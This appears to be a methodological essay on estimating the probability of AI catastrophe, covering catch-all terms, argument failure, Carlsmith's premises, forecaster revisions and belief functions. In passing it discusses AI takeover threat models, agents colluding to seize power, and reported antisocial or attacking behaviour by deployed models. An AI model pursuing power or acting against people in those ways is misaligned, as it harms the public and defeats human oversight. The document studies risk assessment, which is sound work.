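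The 50% also depends on how the analyst divides the possibilities. Suppose she gives a 50% chance to AI killing everyone by 2050 because she knows nothing about it. If she gives 50% to it happening by 2100 for the same reason, her answers imply that it can't happen between 2050 and 2100. If she gives 50% each to extinction, permanent dictatorship and a flourishing society, her probabilities for three incompatible futures add up to 150%.

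Harms gives a similar example. Someone could estimate the chance of surviving superhuman AI one year at a time, and give each year 99% because that sounds reasonable. Over a century, the chance of catastrophe would be 63%. Giving 99% to each decade instead would make the figure about 10%.

The same problem arises with continuous quantities. In *Disjunctions, Antipredictions, Etc*, Yudkowsky considers how long an AI system would take to become vastly more intelligent by improving itself. He argues that it will probably take either fewer than 10¹⁵ sequential operations on a 2-gigahertz processor (less than a week) or more than 10¹⁹ (more than a century). His reason is that he thinks the range in between is not very wide.

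The range from 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁹ operations looks narrow because Yudkowsky counts in powers of ten. If the possibilities run from 10⁹ to 10¹⁹ operations, or half a second to about 160 years, that range covers four of the ten powers of ten. It gets 40% of the probability if each power is equally likely, but more than 99.9% if each year is equally likely. Yudkowsky calls his version of the argument naive, but a more careful version would still need a reason to prefer one scale over the other.

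Indifference works well for dice and lotteries, where the physical setup gives people a reason to treat each result as equally likely. Nobody has found a comparable way to divide the possible futures of AI. Grossi got a risk of 6.25% when he applied even odds to layers of protection and 20% when he applied them to endings. The 50% is more useful as a check on other people's claims. Someone who says she knows nothing about the outcome and then reports 1% or 99% must be relying on information she hasn't stated.

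### Good outcomes as a narrow target

Yudkowsky and Soares think ignorance about superhuman AI should give people little comfort. In *Are you just pessimistic?*, part of the online supplement to their book, they imagine a reader who has heard both hopeful and frightening stories and settles on a medium-sized probability. They compare this with the prediction that in 200 years there will be exactly eight whales, all purple. People could invent hundreds of stories in which that happens and hundreds in which it doesn't, but the odds would still be far from even, because the outcome is so specific that it won't happen unless something powerful is steering toward it.

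They think a good future for humans is similarly specific. Researchers are trying to build systems far smarter than people and will probably succeed eventually. Current methods give people very little control over what goals such systems have, and most of the possible goals would be bad for humans. Quirk, in *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?*, quotes a related passage from the book about a lottery. Nobody knows which numbers a player will choose or which will come up, but that uncertainty supports a confident prediction that the player will lose.

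The prediction about the lottery is safe because the draw makes every combination equally likely, but training an AI system isn't a random draw from all possible goals. segyges makes a similar point about evolution in *Counting arguments and AI*. A random process would be very unlikely to assemble the protein that detects green light from scratch, but evolution can make it fairly easily by modifying the one that detects red. If developers start with systems that have learned from human writing, the resulting goals may be much closer to human ones than randomly drawn goals would be.

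Harms doubts that training will get close enough. The data contain patterns that developers didn't intend to teach, and systems trained on human approval learn to say what people want to hear. He argues that if slaveholders had trained a system this way, it would have learned to defend slavery.

The size of the target also depends on which outcome is being estimated. A future that fulfills humanity's deepest hopes may be very specific, but many mediocre futures still contain living people. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that humans are almost never the most efficient solution to a problem, so a system that didn't care about them would have no reason to keep them. That is a claim about how such a system would behave, and counting possible futures can't establish it.

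The argument therefore offers limited support if the wider theory fails. Suppose someone is 80% confident that her argument is sound, and certain of catastrophe if it is. To reach an overall estimate of 95%, she must put the chance of catastrophe at 75% if the argument is unsound. A narrow target might justify that figure if she were wrong only about *which* goals a system would have, but not if advanced AI turned out to be a controllable tool with no goals of its own.

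Several critics object to this degree of confidence. Bentham's Bulldog points out that even if each of his five safeguards had a 90% chance of failing, there would be only a 59% chance of them all failing. Lawfare identifies three questions that the book leaves open: how hard it is to make AI safe, whether an unsafe system could overthrow humanity, and what will happen before the first superhuman system is built. If catastrophe depends on all three answers being bad, someone who is 95% sure of catastrophe must be about 98% sure that each answer is bad. Even a sympathetic *Book Review* accepts the thesis only with "probably" added before "dies".

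In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complain that Yudkowsky and Soares's book lacks the evidence its title would lead readers to expect. Chilson (2026), in *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, calls the book's thesis an extraordinary claim that needs extraordinary evidence. But a claim is extraordinary only relative to some prior, and Yudkowsky and Soares see survival as the outcome that needs a special explanation.

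Harms replies that the book's thesis is that everyone would die, not that readers should be more than 90% sure of it. He thinks a non-expert who read one short book and became as pessimistic as its authors would be making a mistake. He says their confidence comes from years of looking for solutions and finding none. That failed search is some evidence that the problem is hard, but outsiders can't easily judge how thorough it was. Yudkowsky and Soares say that a fifty-fifty chance would be more than enough to justify an aggressive international response.

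Allowing for argument failure still leaves the two sides far apart. If an estimate of 95% and the reviewer's 2.6% each have a 20% chance of resting on a bad argument, and the chance of catastrophe is 20% if the argument is bad, the estimates become 80% and 6.1%. The gap narrows from 92 percentage points to 74.

### Catastrophes that didn't happen

The last answer is that unknowns should lower the estimate, because people have often predicted catastrophes that never came and because societies respond to danger. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) describes the many technological apocalypses people have expected and the similar ways these ideas have spread. The similarity suggests a common cause that has little to do with how plausible each prediction is, although each should still be judged on its own reasoning.

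Pessimists Archive's *Is AI Fear this Century's Overpopulation Scare?* likens Yudkowsky to Paul Ehrlich, who predicted disaster from overpopulation and later maintained that only his dates were wrong. It quotes Stewart Brand, a former Ehrlich supporter, asking how many years must pass without the world ending before a forecaster accepts that his reason for expecting it to end was wrong. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* presents evidence that Yudkowsky made a dramatic and seemingly overconfident prediction at each stage of his career.

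A forecaster's poor record is a reason to trust their argument less, which raises P(not-A), the probability that the argument is unsound. It doesn't by itself lower P(X | not-A), the probability of the predicted event if the argument is unsound. Someone who stops believing a warning should return to the probability they held before hearing it. To go lower, they have to use past predictions as a base rate and defend the claim that warnings about AI resemble them.

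Alexander rejects that step in another Astral Codex Ten essay. People once worried about coffee, which turned out to be safe, but that is almost no evidence about AI. The record of extinction predictions also has an observer-selection effect, because nobody would be alive to record a correct one. Predictions of smaller disasters are a better test, because people survive those disasters.

That record is mixed. The European Environment Agency has published two volumes of case studies called *Late lessons from early warnings*. Hansen and Tickner write in *The precautionary principle and false alarms* that in most of the cases, people had early warnings and took no preventive action. The agency chose the cases for their lessons, so they can't show what share of warnings are right, and neither can a collection of failed prophecies.

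Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007), in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*, looked for cases in which governments had regulated a danger that was minor or didn't exist. They found 88 cases that people had called false alarms, and set out to identify which ones really were. As the word "mistaken" in their title implies, people can wrongly call a warning a false alarm, so anyone who counts failed warnings needs to make the same check.

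Prevention complicates the count further. PreventionWeb notes that five of the agency's case studies show the benefits of responding quickly to an early warning. A successful response prevents the harm that would have confirmed the warning. Before 2000, for example, programmers around the world repaired software that stored years as two digits. Few serious failures followed, and people still disagree about whether the repairs prevented more or the danger was small to begin with.

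Past responses give some reason to expect future ones. However, an analyst who has already counted future responses as obstacles, as Carlsmith did, shouldn't lower her estimate for them again. AI might also be harder to respond to than earlier dangers. *Wizards and prophets of AI* argues that a rogue system would be an intelligent adversary able to make and carry out plans. The more someone trusts humans to overcome any challenge, the more she should worry about a non-human system gaining the same ability.

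Astral Codex Ten quotes a version of the track-record argument about AI, in which safety advocates worried about systems trained with 10²³ computing operations, then 10²⁴, and both turned out to be safe. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 50% chance that no amount of computing is dangerous, and a 5% chance that danger begins at each of the next ten tenfold increases. If the first two increases cause no harm, her probability that danger lies somewhere ahead falls from 50% to 44%. But her probability that the very next increase is dangerous rises from 5% to 5.6%, because there are fewer remaining points where danger could begin.

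### What the disagreement turns on

The choice of prior affects the result most, and the evidence for any particular choice is weak. AI researchers who give a 5% chance of extinction have often heard the same arguments that the analyst is trying to set aside, so a survey of experts is not a neutral starting point. A comment on *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk* attributes much of the dispute among machine-learning researchers to how far they trust abstract arguments to support strong conclusions without directly relevant data. Someone who distrusts such arguments will give a high P(not-A) to any theory of AI catastrophe, and will usually expect life to continue roughly as before if the theory fails.

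That caution doesn't justify extreme confidence. On his earlier blog, Slate Star Codex, Alexander quoted a skeptic who put the chance of human-level AI this century at about one in a million or less. If there were a 1% chance that the skeptic's reasoning was wrong, the estimate could hold only if the chance of human-level AI in that case were no more than about 1 in 10,000. The AI researchers surveyed in 2024 gave even odds that machines would outperform people at every task by 2042. They may be wrong, and human-level AI may be harmless, but it is hard to see how anyone could have been so sure that it wouldn't arrive this century.

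People also disagree about whether any reason for concern would remain if the main argument failed. The fear about the Brookhaven collider came from a specific hypothesis about strangelets, and few people would worry about colliding gold nuclei without a hypothesis like that. With AI, companies are deliberately trying to build systems more capable than people. Alexander would say that this is worrying even without a detailed theory, as the starship would be. But people can design and test AI systems before releasing them, which they couldn't do with a starship.

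The remaining risk also depends on which outcome is being estimated and which part of the argument has failed. If Carlsmith is wrong because nobody can build the systems he describes by 2070, most of the danger he has in mind disappears for that period. If he is wrong because the systems are easy to control, people could still use them to do great harm. Carlsmith's addition for other routes implied a 1–2% chance of a power-seeking catastrophe if one of his premises was false. The reviewer's 8% covers misuse, which Carlsmith excluded, so an analyst estimating the risk of any AI catastrophe should use a higher P(X | not-A) than one estimating the risk of takeover.

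We have more evidence about whether surprises in AI have favored safety or harm, but it is mixed. Progress has mostly been faster than people expected. Alexander made this point about the years from 2017 to 2023, and researchers have since moved their forecasts earlier. Faster progress leaves less time to prepare, although it isn't itself a harm.

The behavior of AI systems is harder to interpret. Bentham's Bulldog wrote that existing models are nice and friendly, and he takes this as a sign that ordinary training works. Harms disagrees, citing antisocial behavior by Microsoft's Sydney, OpenAI's GPT-4o and xAI's Grok. When Harms raised this with him, Bentham's Bulldog said the models were not so much "nice" as lacking in agency, meaning they did little on their own. If so, years of harmless chatbots are weak evidence about systems that can act, and the attack by OpenAI's agents later in 2026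 is more relevant.

Harms also says he wouldn't believe today's models were safe even if every test went well, because a weak system can look friendly whatever its goals are. He can consistently treat misbehavior as strong evidence and good behavior as weak evidence only if he thinks even a dangerous system would rarely misbehave in a test. Suppose a dangerous system would misbehave in 10% of tests and a safe one in 5%. One case of misbehavior would then double the odds that the system is dangerous, and one clean result would lower them by only about 5%. But about 13 independent clean results would cancel out one case of misbehavior, so an analyst who counts only the misbehavior will overestimate the risk.

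## Combining the adjustments and reporting the result

After looking for missing obstacles, setting a catch-all and judging how likely her argument is to fail, an analyst has several corrections to make to one estimate. Their order affects the result, which will be wrong if two corrections cover the same omission.

### Counting each omission once

A missing route belongs in the catch-all if the model is sound, and under argument failure if the route is missing because the model is wrong. To tell which, the analyst can ask what she would do if she learned of the route tomorrow. The catch-all should cover it if she would add it to her list and change nothing else. If she would have to throw the list away, it is argument failure. The engineer with the basement pump could have added the power cut to her three faults, but the gravity drain made all three irrelevant.

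Some routes could go either in the catch-all or in the allowance for a wrong model. Suppose thousands of AI agents, each too limited to count as one of Carlsmith's APS systems, seized power by working together. The analyst could treat this as one more way around his premises, or as a sign that individual systems are the wrong thing to study. Counting the route only once matters more than where she puts it. She should record her choice, because otherwise she may count the same worry twice, once when she sets the catch-all and again when she judges the argument.

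P(X | not-A), the probability of catastrophe if the argument fails, covers every route, including those nobody has thought of, so she shouldn't add the catch-all to it. If she based the catch-all on NASA's ratios, which already cover some argument failure, she should use a lower P(not-A).

### A worked example

Carlsmith's premises multiply to 5.1%. Every other input in this table is an illustration.

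| Step | Input | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside-model estimate | Carlsmith's six premises | | 5.1% |
| Unlisted obstacle | 20% chance of stopping a catastrophe by the listed route | 5.1% × 0.8 | 4.1% |
| Catch-all | 3% chance of a catastrophe by an unlisted route | 1 − (0.959 × 0.97) | 7.0% |
| Argument failure | 25% chance of failure, and a 10% chance of catastrophe in that case | 0.75 × 7.0% + 0.25 × 10% | 7.7% |

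The catch-all step assumes that the listed and unlisted routes are independent, so the result is slightly less than the sum of their probabilities.

The obstacle comes before the catch-all because it affects only the listed route. An obstacle that could stop any kind of AI catastrophe, such as a worldwide shutdown of large data centers, should come after the catch-all. The third figure would then be 6.4% instead of 7.0%.

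The analyst allows for argument failure last because the 7.0% applies only if the argument is sound. If she allowed for it first and then added the catch-all, she would get 8.4%, but she would be counting the unlisted routes twice in cases where the 10% already covers them.

The increase from 5.1% to 7.7% depends heavily on the 10% figure. The next table shows the effect of changing one input at a time.

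| Input | Value used | Low and high values | Overall estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the obstacle works | 20% | 0% and 50% | 8.5% and 6.6% |
| Catch-all | 3% | 1% and 9% | 6.3% and 12.1% |
| Chance that the argument fails | 25% | 10% and 50% | 7.3% and 8.5% |
| Probability if the argument fails | 10% | 1% and 50% | 5.5% and 17.7% |

The probability if the argument fails has the largest effect, partly because its range is so wide, as people have little evidence for choosing a value. The chance that the argument fails hardly matters here, but only because the probability if it fails, 10%, is close to the 7.0% it replaces. If that probability were 50%, raising the chance of failure from 10% to 50% would raise the overall estimate from 11.3% to 28.5%.

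Changing one input at a time also understates the uncertainty. The analyst gets 2.3% if she sets all four inputs to whichever of these values lowers the result, and 31.8% if she sets them all to whichever raises it. All four are unlikely to be wrong in the same direction, but they could easily be if she is generally too worried or too relaxed about AI.

### From 37.5% to 3.38% to 17.42%

The blogger Robins has published two sets of adjustments to much the same argument. His *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why* (2026) works through 11 claims against the idea that AI will destroy humanity, such as that human-level AI is a long way off. The probabilities he gave these claims in 2025 implied a 37.5% chance of doom.

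That seemed far too high to him, so he multiplied it by three factors. He used 0.75 because earlier predictions of humanity's end had all been wrong, 0.2 because superforecasters thought the risk was tiny, and 0.6 because AI developers and governments weren't behaving as if they expected a disaster. Their product is 0.09, which brought his estimate down to 3.38%.

Robins called these numbers Bayes factors, but he multiplied the probability by them instead of the odds. A *Bayes factor* is how many times more likely some evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false, and it multiplies the odds of the claim. A probability of 37.5% is odds of 0.6, and multiplying those odds by 0.09 gives 0.054, or a probability of 5.1%. As a commenter on his first post pointed out, multiplying the probability meant that Robins's answer could never be more than about 9%, however strong the argument for doom.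 If he had been 99% sure of doom and applied the factors to the odds, he would still have ended up at 90%.

The factors also overlap. The superforecasters presumably knew that earlier prophecies had failed and that governments were not alarmed. If they allowed for these facts in their forecasts, Robins counted them twice. In a debate about the post with Liron Shapira, who thinks AI has about a 50% chance of killing everyone, Robins revised his factors, which raised his estimate to 8%.

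By August 2026 he had dropped two of the three factors. He now thinks most earlier doomsday predictions came from people with little connection to the science, whereas leading AI researchers are warning about their own field. He adds that the record of extinction predictions is subject to an observer-selection effect. He also no longer thinks the developers' behavior shows that they believe AI is safe. They may see the danger but continue because of competition, or because they think the benefits are worth it. Many have since spoken up, including more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies who signed a statement in July 2026 calling for the US government to help pace AI progress.

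Robins kept the superforecasters but changed how he used them. Their median estimate of the chance that AI kills at least a tenth of humanity by 2050 was 0.88%. His own inside-model estimate had risen to 42.22%. He gave theirs 60% of the weight and his own 40%:

0.6 × 0.88% + 0.4 × 42.22% = 17.42%.

He gave the superforecasters no extra weight because they had earned their reputation on short-term, repeatable questions and had underestimated AI progress. They had put only a 2.3% chance on AI reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI did reach it by then.

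Hardly any of the rise in Robins's estimate from 3.38% to 17.42% came from new evidence about AI. His new inside-model estimate would have given 3.8% with the old factors. He says most of the increase came from changing his method, and he calls the 60% weight he gave superforecasters largely arbitrary. The 80% weight he says he gave them the year before would have produced 9.1%. He also mentions that he could have averaged on a logarithmic scale. Averaging the logarithms of the odds with the same 60% weight gives 4.9%.

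His new method has the same form as the formula for argument failure, with a 60% chance that his argument fails and a 0.88% chance of catastrophe if it does. This improves on the three factors because readers can see his assumptions and disagree with them. But the superforecasters' 0.88% is already an overall estimate. An analyst who lowered her own figure because she distrusted her argument, and then averaged it with theirs for the same reason, would count her distrust twice.

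### Uncertain inputs and a fixed structure

In 2022 a health economist proposed another way to adjust Carlsmith's estimate, in an essay contest held by the Future Fund, a philanthropic organization. The method came from Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord, who had used it to study why astronomers see no signs of alien civilizations.

The economist asked 42 people interested in AI risk for their probabilities for each step in a version of Carlsmith's argument that assumed someone would build human-level AI. A computer then picked one person's answer at random for each step, multiplied the answers, and repeated this 5,000 times. The economist wanted to know how the results were spread out, because one very low answer makes the product low however high the others are.

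About half of the runs gave a risk below 3%, and about 5% gave a risk of 50% or more. The economist summarized the results with a geometric mean of the odds, which was about 1.6%. The estimate that ignored the uncertainty was 18.7%.

Most of that drop comes from the choice of average. Suppose a risk is equally likely to be 0.1% or 30%. The ordinary average is about 15%, but the geometric mean of the odds corresponds to only 2%. An insurer covering 1,000 separate risks like this should expect about 150 claims, and would soon go bankrupt if its premiums covered only 20. The ordinary average is the right one for estimating the chance that something will happen, as it was for the motor's burnout rate. In the economist's simulation, that average was still roughly 15%.

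The spread is useful for other purposes, such as deciding what to study. If the real risk is probably either very low or very high, finding out which could prevent a great deal of wasted effort or a disaster. The economist suggested studying whether people could contain an AI system that tried to take power, because answers about that step differed clearly between the low-risk and high-risk runs.

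However, the method can't detect a structural error, because all 5,000 runs multiply the same steps. No run includes a way around a premise, an obstacle that nobody listed, or the possibility that the argument is about the wrong thing. Adding a 3% catch-all would leave no run below 3%, so the essay's main finding, that the risk is more likely than not to be below 3%, would no longer hold.

The economist tested a shorter version that merged some of the steps. It produced somewhat fewer very low results and left the geometric mean largely unchanged. The comparison checks whether the result depends on how the argument is divided into steps, but if the argument is wrong, the shorter version is wrong too. The economist acknowledged that the essay dealt with parameter uncertainty and that structural uncertainty needed separate work.

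### Saying which estimate it is

The AI researcher Richard Ngo distinguishes between reporting the result of a model and reporting a figure adjusted for what the model leaves out. Both are worth publishing, but readers need to know which one they have. Someone who mistook Robins's 17.42% for an unadjusted result might give the superforecasters 60% of the weight a second time and arrive at 7.5%. Two people who agree about every step of an argument can also appear to disagree if one reports the unadjusted 42% and the other the adjusted 17%.

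Carlsmith didn't say which kind of figure his update to above 10% was, so an analyst who wants to build on it can't tell whether to still add a catch-all.

The inside-model estimate is easier to check, because critics can examine each step. Reporting it also preserves independent judgment. If everyone moves their estimate most of the way toward the last published median and reports only the result, the next median will mostly repeat the last one. Normal Tech warns that something similar could happen in forecasting tournaments that reward people for predicting one another's answers. The estimates might converge even though nobody has learned anything about AI.

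Decisions should be based on the overall estimate. In the worked example, the analyst should state the outcome and the date, and give the inside-model estimate of 5.1% and the overall estimate of 7.7%. She should list each adjustment and her reason for it, and say that the overall estimate would be 5.5% or 17.7% if the probability of the outcome when the argument fails were 1% or 50% instead of 10%. A reader who disagrees with the 10% can then replace it without redoing the rest of the analysis.

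### The case against a single number

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who wrote the Normal Tech essay, would object to the 7.7% even when it is reported with all of this information. They point out that a model can't be used to estimate the chance that it is wrong, or what the risk would be if it were. A forecaster who allows for these has to guess them, however good the rest of the model is. This is true of the worked example, where the input with the largest effect is one of the guesses.

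They don't mind people making such guesses privately or for academic purposes. But a government that restricts what people can do should be able to explain why, and it can't if its reason is a probability that nobody knows how to justify.

Narayanan and Kapoor also think precise-looking numbers are a poor way to communicate risk, because experts turn vague fears into percentages that policymakers then translate back into vague fears. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself as a techno-optimist because she put the chance of doom at only 15%. They say this is about a thousand times higher than any figure they would call techno-optimistic.

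Lohn would still ask experts for a probability, but would also ask how strong the evidence is that the catastrophe will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't. He writes the answers as a triplet, [C, N, I], where C is certainty that there will be a catastrophe, N is certainty that there won't be one, and I is ignorance. The three add up to 1.

For the half-seen die, with one star, two blank faces and three unseen ones, the triplet is [1/6, 2/6, 3/6]. Belief is C (1/6), and Plausibility is C + I (4/6). Lohn calculates the probability as C / (C + N), which is 1/3. This formula leaves out the unseen faces, so it gives the same answer as assuming stars are as common on them as on the seen faces.

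Triplets can show what a disagreement is about. In one study, a group of AI skeptics put the chance of an existential catastrophe at 0.1%, and a group of people concerned about AI put it at 25%. Lohn shows that both groups could have the same Belief. If the skeptics' triplet were [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] and the concerned group's were [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998], they would agree about the evidence for catastrophe and disagree only about how much evidence there is against it. Lohn thinks they probably disagree about the evidence for catastrophe too, because the concerned group was impressed that more intelligent species had driven others extinct, while the skeptics thought that sweeping changes usually happen slowly.

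Lohn's method can also describe doubt about an argument. In his example, an expert gives a triplet of [0.2, 0.8, 0], but an analyst considers the expert only 30% reliable. The analyst multiplies C and N by 0.3 and counts the rest as ignorance, which gives [0.06, 0.24, 0.7]. The probability is still 20%, but Belief falls to 6% and Plausibility rises to 76%.

If the argument in the worked example has a 25% chance of failing, the same discount turns the 7.0% into a triplet of about [0.05, 0.70, 0.25]. Belief is 5% and Plausibility is 30%. She would get the same two figures as overall estimates by setting the probability of catastrophe if the argument fails to 0% and to 100%. She can therefore report how much she doubts the argument without guessing how likely catastrophe would be if it were wrong. Using C / (C + N) would give 7.0% again, because it amounts to assuming that catastrophe is equally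 likely whether the argument holds or fails.

Belief and Plausibility also have problems. Lohn imagines two experts who are 15% and 20% confident in a catastrophe. To combine their views, an analyst has to decide whether the remaining 85% and 80% represent ignorance or evidence against catastrophe. If they represent ignorance, the combined Belief in catastrophe is 1 − (0.85 × 0.8), or 0.32. If they represent evidence against catastrophe, the experts contradict each other on 0.15 × 0.8 + 0.85 × 0.2, or 0.29, of the total weight. *Dempster's rule* removes the contradictory part and scales up the rest, while *Yager's rule* counts it as ignorance.

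| What the remaining 85% and 80% mean | How the analyst combines the experts | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Either rule | 0.32 | 1 |
| Evidence against | Dempster's rule | 0.042 | 0.042 |
| Evidence against | Yager's rule | 0.03 | 0.32 |
| Evidence against, from experts who are 30% reliable | Dempster's rule | 0.078 | 0.58 |
| Evidence against, from experts who are 30% reliable | Yager's rule | 0.076 | 0.59 |
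| The same, but both experts used the same evidence | Logarithmic pooling, a kind of average | 0.052 | 0.75 |

The same two experts' answers can produce a Belief of 3% or 32%, depending on these choices. Dempster's and Yager's rules are both meant for experts with independent evidence, and people who have read the same articles about AI don't have that. Lohn calls the variety of methods and results an important shortcoming. He also accepts that experts may be worse at judging Belief and Plausibility than probability, because they have had less practice. His main aim is to make clear what people know and don't know, and asking the two extra questions does that even if nobody combines the answers.

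### Why decisions still need a weighting

Suppose the observer can pay $4 for a bet that pays $10 if the die lands on a star. She should take it if the chance of a star is above 40%. If she assumes that stars are as common on the unseen faces as on the seen ones, the chance is 1/3, and she should refuse. If she gives each unseen face a 50% chance of having a star, the chance is 5/12, or about 42%, and she should accept. Belief and Plausibility put the chance between 17% and 67%, but she still has to accept or refuse, and either choice means acting as if she had a view about the unseen faces.

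We can write any such view as

P(star) = C + w × I,

where w is the share of her ignorance that she counts as stars. Setting w to 0 gives Belief, and setting it to 1 gives Plausibility. A w of 1/3 gives Lohn's probability, and a w of 1/2 gives 5/12. For an argument about AI, w is the probability if the argument fails. Leaving it out of the report is reasonable, but anyone who acts on the report has to supply a value, even if they don't notice that they are doing it.

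This is also a problem for Narayanan and Kapoor, who think governments should reject restrictions on AI development as unnecessary and likely to increase the risk. A commenter on their essay replied that uncertainty weakens the arguments on both sides. If nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how anyone can be confident that restrictions are unnecessary.

Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that are compatible with a range of risk estimates and that help even if the risk is negligible. The commenter thought such policies should also help if the risk is high. When a policy helps in both cases, nobody needs to settle on a probability. But some decisions have no option that works well across the range. A company with a finished model has to release it or hold it back, and a government that waits for better evidence lets development continue.

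A range can show whether the uncertainty matters to a particular decision. In the worked example, the overall risk is between about 5% and 30%, depending on the probability if the argument fails. A precaution worth taking whenever the risk is above 1% is worth taking anywhere in that range, and one worth taking only above 50% isn't worth taking anywhere in it. For either decision, there is no need to argue about whether the best estimate is 7.7% or 17.7%.

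The hard cases are those where the threshold for acting falls inside the range. Suppose a precaution is worth taking when the risk is above 10%. The overall estimate reaches 10% when the risk if the argument fails is about 19%, so the analyst only has to judge whether that risk is above or below 19%. She doesn't need to know whether it is 5% or 15%, since she would decide against the precaution in both cases.

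## Revising the estimate when an unlisted route appears

Suppose the analyst in the worked example publishes her figures: 4.1% for the listed route, a 3% catch-all, and 7.0% for the two together if the argument is sound. The following year, a colleague describes a route to catastrophe she had never considered, and the analyst gives it a 2% chance. She has to decide whether to take the 2% out of the catch-all or add it on top.

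She set the 3% aside for routes like this one, so she should begin by moving 2 percentage points from the catch-all to the list. The catch-all drops to 1% and the total stays at 7.0%. If she added the new route and left the catch-all at 3%, the total would be 8.8%, but she might be counting the route twice, once on the list and once in the catch-all.

### Learning from the discovery

Finding an unlisted route is also evidence about how many others are missing. Suppose the analyst had thought there was a 75% chance that her list lacked one route and a 25% chance that it lacked three, with each missing route carrying a 2% risk. If we ignore the small chance of failure by more than one route, her allowance for unlisted routes was 0.75 × 2% + 0.25 × 6%, or 3%. She also thought that a year of searching had a 20% chance of finding a missing route if there was one, and a 60% chance if there were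 three.

The chance of a discovery was then 0.75 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.6, or 30%, and each possibility contributed half of that. Now that a route has turned up, she should think it equally likely that the list lacked one route or three. Her estimate for the missing routes is therefore the average of 2% and 6%, or 4%. The new route accounts for 2 percentage points of this, which leaves 2% for the catch-all.

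| Treatment | New route | Catch-all | Total if the argument is sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the discovery | – | 3% | 7.0% |
| Transfer only | 2% | 1% | 7.0% |
| Transfer, then update on the discovery | 2% | 2% | 7.9% |
| New route added, catch-all unchanged | 2% | 3% | 8.8% |

With the same allowance for argument failure as before, the overall estimate rises from 7.7% to 8.4%.

The size of the second update depends on how the route was found. If a search was equally likely to find something whether one route was missing or three, the discovery is no evidence about whether others are missing, and the transfer is enough. To justify leaving the catch-all at 3%, the analyst would have to be 75% sure that three routes had been missing. A route that a newcomer points out within an hour is stronger evidence that the list is missing others than a route that several teams found after years of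 work.

Before doing any of this, she should check that the route is new. If she had already estimated the risk from a broad category that includes it, she should take the 2% out of that category's estimate. If the route shows that her model is wrong, she should count it under argument failure instead.

### Why the total should not keep climbing

The discovery raised the total in this example, but a year without a discovery would have lowered it. The chance that three routes were missing would have fallen from 25% to about 14%, and the catch-all from 3% to about 2.6%. Weighting the two results by their probabilities gives 0.3 × 4% + 0.7 × 2.57%, which equals the 3% she started with.

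If an analyst's probabilities are consistent, her estimate before a search must equal the average of the estimates she might hold afterwards, weighted by how likely she is to hold each one. If she expects next year's discoveries to take her from 7% to 9% on average, she has a reason to say 9% now. She can still expect to find new routes without expecting her estimate to rise, because its catch-all term already allows for unlisted routes.

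Suppose an analyst gives each year a 30% chance of a discovery that raises the total, and the total rises five years in a row. By her estimate, the chance of that was about 1 in 400, so her catch-all for unlisted routes was probably too small. Two rises in a row would have had a 9% chance and would be much weaker evidence.

An estimate can rise several times for reasons other than a catch-all that was too small. AI systems may have become more dangerous in ways that affect the listed routes, or the analyst may be giving every new route at least 1% because a smaller number feels dismissive. She can tell these causes apart by recording the reason for each revision. Only rises that come from new routes suggest the catch-all was too small, and if later research keeps lowering her figures for those routes, it may have been about right.

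### Formal rules for new possibilities

Philosophers and economists call the discovery of a new possibility *awareness growth*. The usual Bayesian rule for learning doesn't cover it. Under that rule, someone who learns that A is true replaces her probability for B with P(B | A), which she can do only if she had already considered both A and B as possibilities.

The economists Karni and Vierø proposed a rule for this case in 2013 and called it *reverse Bayesianism*. Steele and Stefánsson (2021), in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, state it for any two incompatible possibilities, A and B, that a person already had in mind:

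P(A) / P(B) = P⁺(A) / P⁺(B),

where P is her probability before the discovery and P⁺ her probability after it. The possibilities have to be simple ones, such as "the motor burned out", and not negations, such as "the motor did not burn out".

Suppose the basement pump has stopped and the engineer thinks one of the three faults on her list must be to blame. The yearly rates are 2% for the motor, 1% for the seal and 3% for the intake, so she gives them probabilities of 33%, 17% and 50%. She then learns that a power cut could also have stopped the pump, and gives that 40%. Under reverse Bayesianism, the other three shrink in proportion, to 20%, 10% and 30%, so the motor is still twice as likely as the seal. The rule doesn't determine how much probability she should give the power cut.

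In the 2013 version, the engineer also does not expect to discover anything. *Predicting the Unpredictable under Subjective Expected Utility* (2024) notes that Karni and Vierø left out beliefs about becoming aware of something new and added them in later work.

The philosophers Wenmackers and Romeijn included an explicit catch-all in their 2016 account of *open-minded Bayesianism*, to stand for the possibility that every theory stated so far is false. An engineer who had reserved 40% for "something else" from the start could move 30 of those points to power cuts and leave 10 in the catch-all. The three listed faults would stay at 20%, 10% and 30%, so the ratios among them would not change.

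Steele and Stefánsson argue that those ratios, which reverse Bayesianism holds fixed, should sometimes change. In one of their examples, a person sees his partner enter his best friend's house on an evening when she had said she would be working late. He becomes convinced that they are having an affair rather than just being warm friends. Then someone suggests that they are planning a surprise party for his birthday, which had never occurred to him. A party would explain the visit without an affair, so he should now think an affair less likely, relative to friendship, than he did before.

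A defender could split the example into two steps, in which the person first becomes aware of the party and keeps his ratios, then learns from it in the ordinary way. Steele and Stefánsson reject this as artificial, because nothing happens between the two steps that he could be learning from. Their objection seems right if the steps are meant to describe how people think. The analyst's transfer and update have the same two steps, but she uses them only to organize her calculation, and she can revise her estimates for the other routes in the second step if the discovery bears on them.

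Steele and Stefánsson accept that the ratios should stay the same when the new possibility is irrelevant to the comparison. The analyst can use this condition to decide which ratios to keep. Discovering a new asteroid gives her no evidence about whether AI misuse is more likely than loss of control, so that ratio should stay the same. If she learns that AI agents can work together without anyone telling them to, the probability of loss of control should probably rise relative to that of misuse.

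Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) loosened Karni and Vierø's earlier rule so that a discovery can rule out possibilities a person had taken seriously, as finding the gravity drain did for the engineer. Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, separates changing the set of possibilities from assigning probabilities to the new set, and argues that a rule for assigning the probabilities needs an account of how the set changes.

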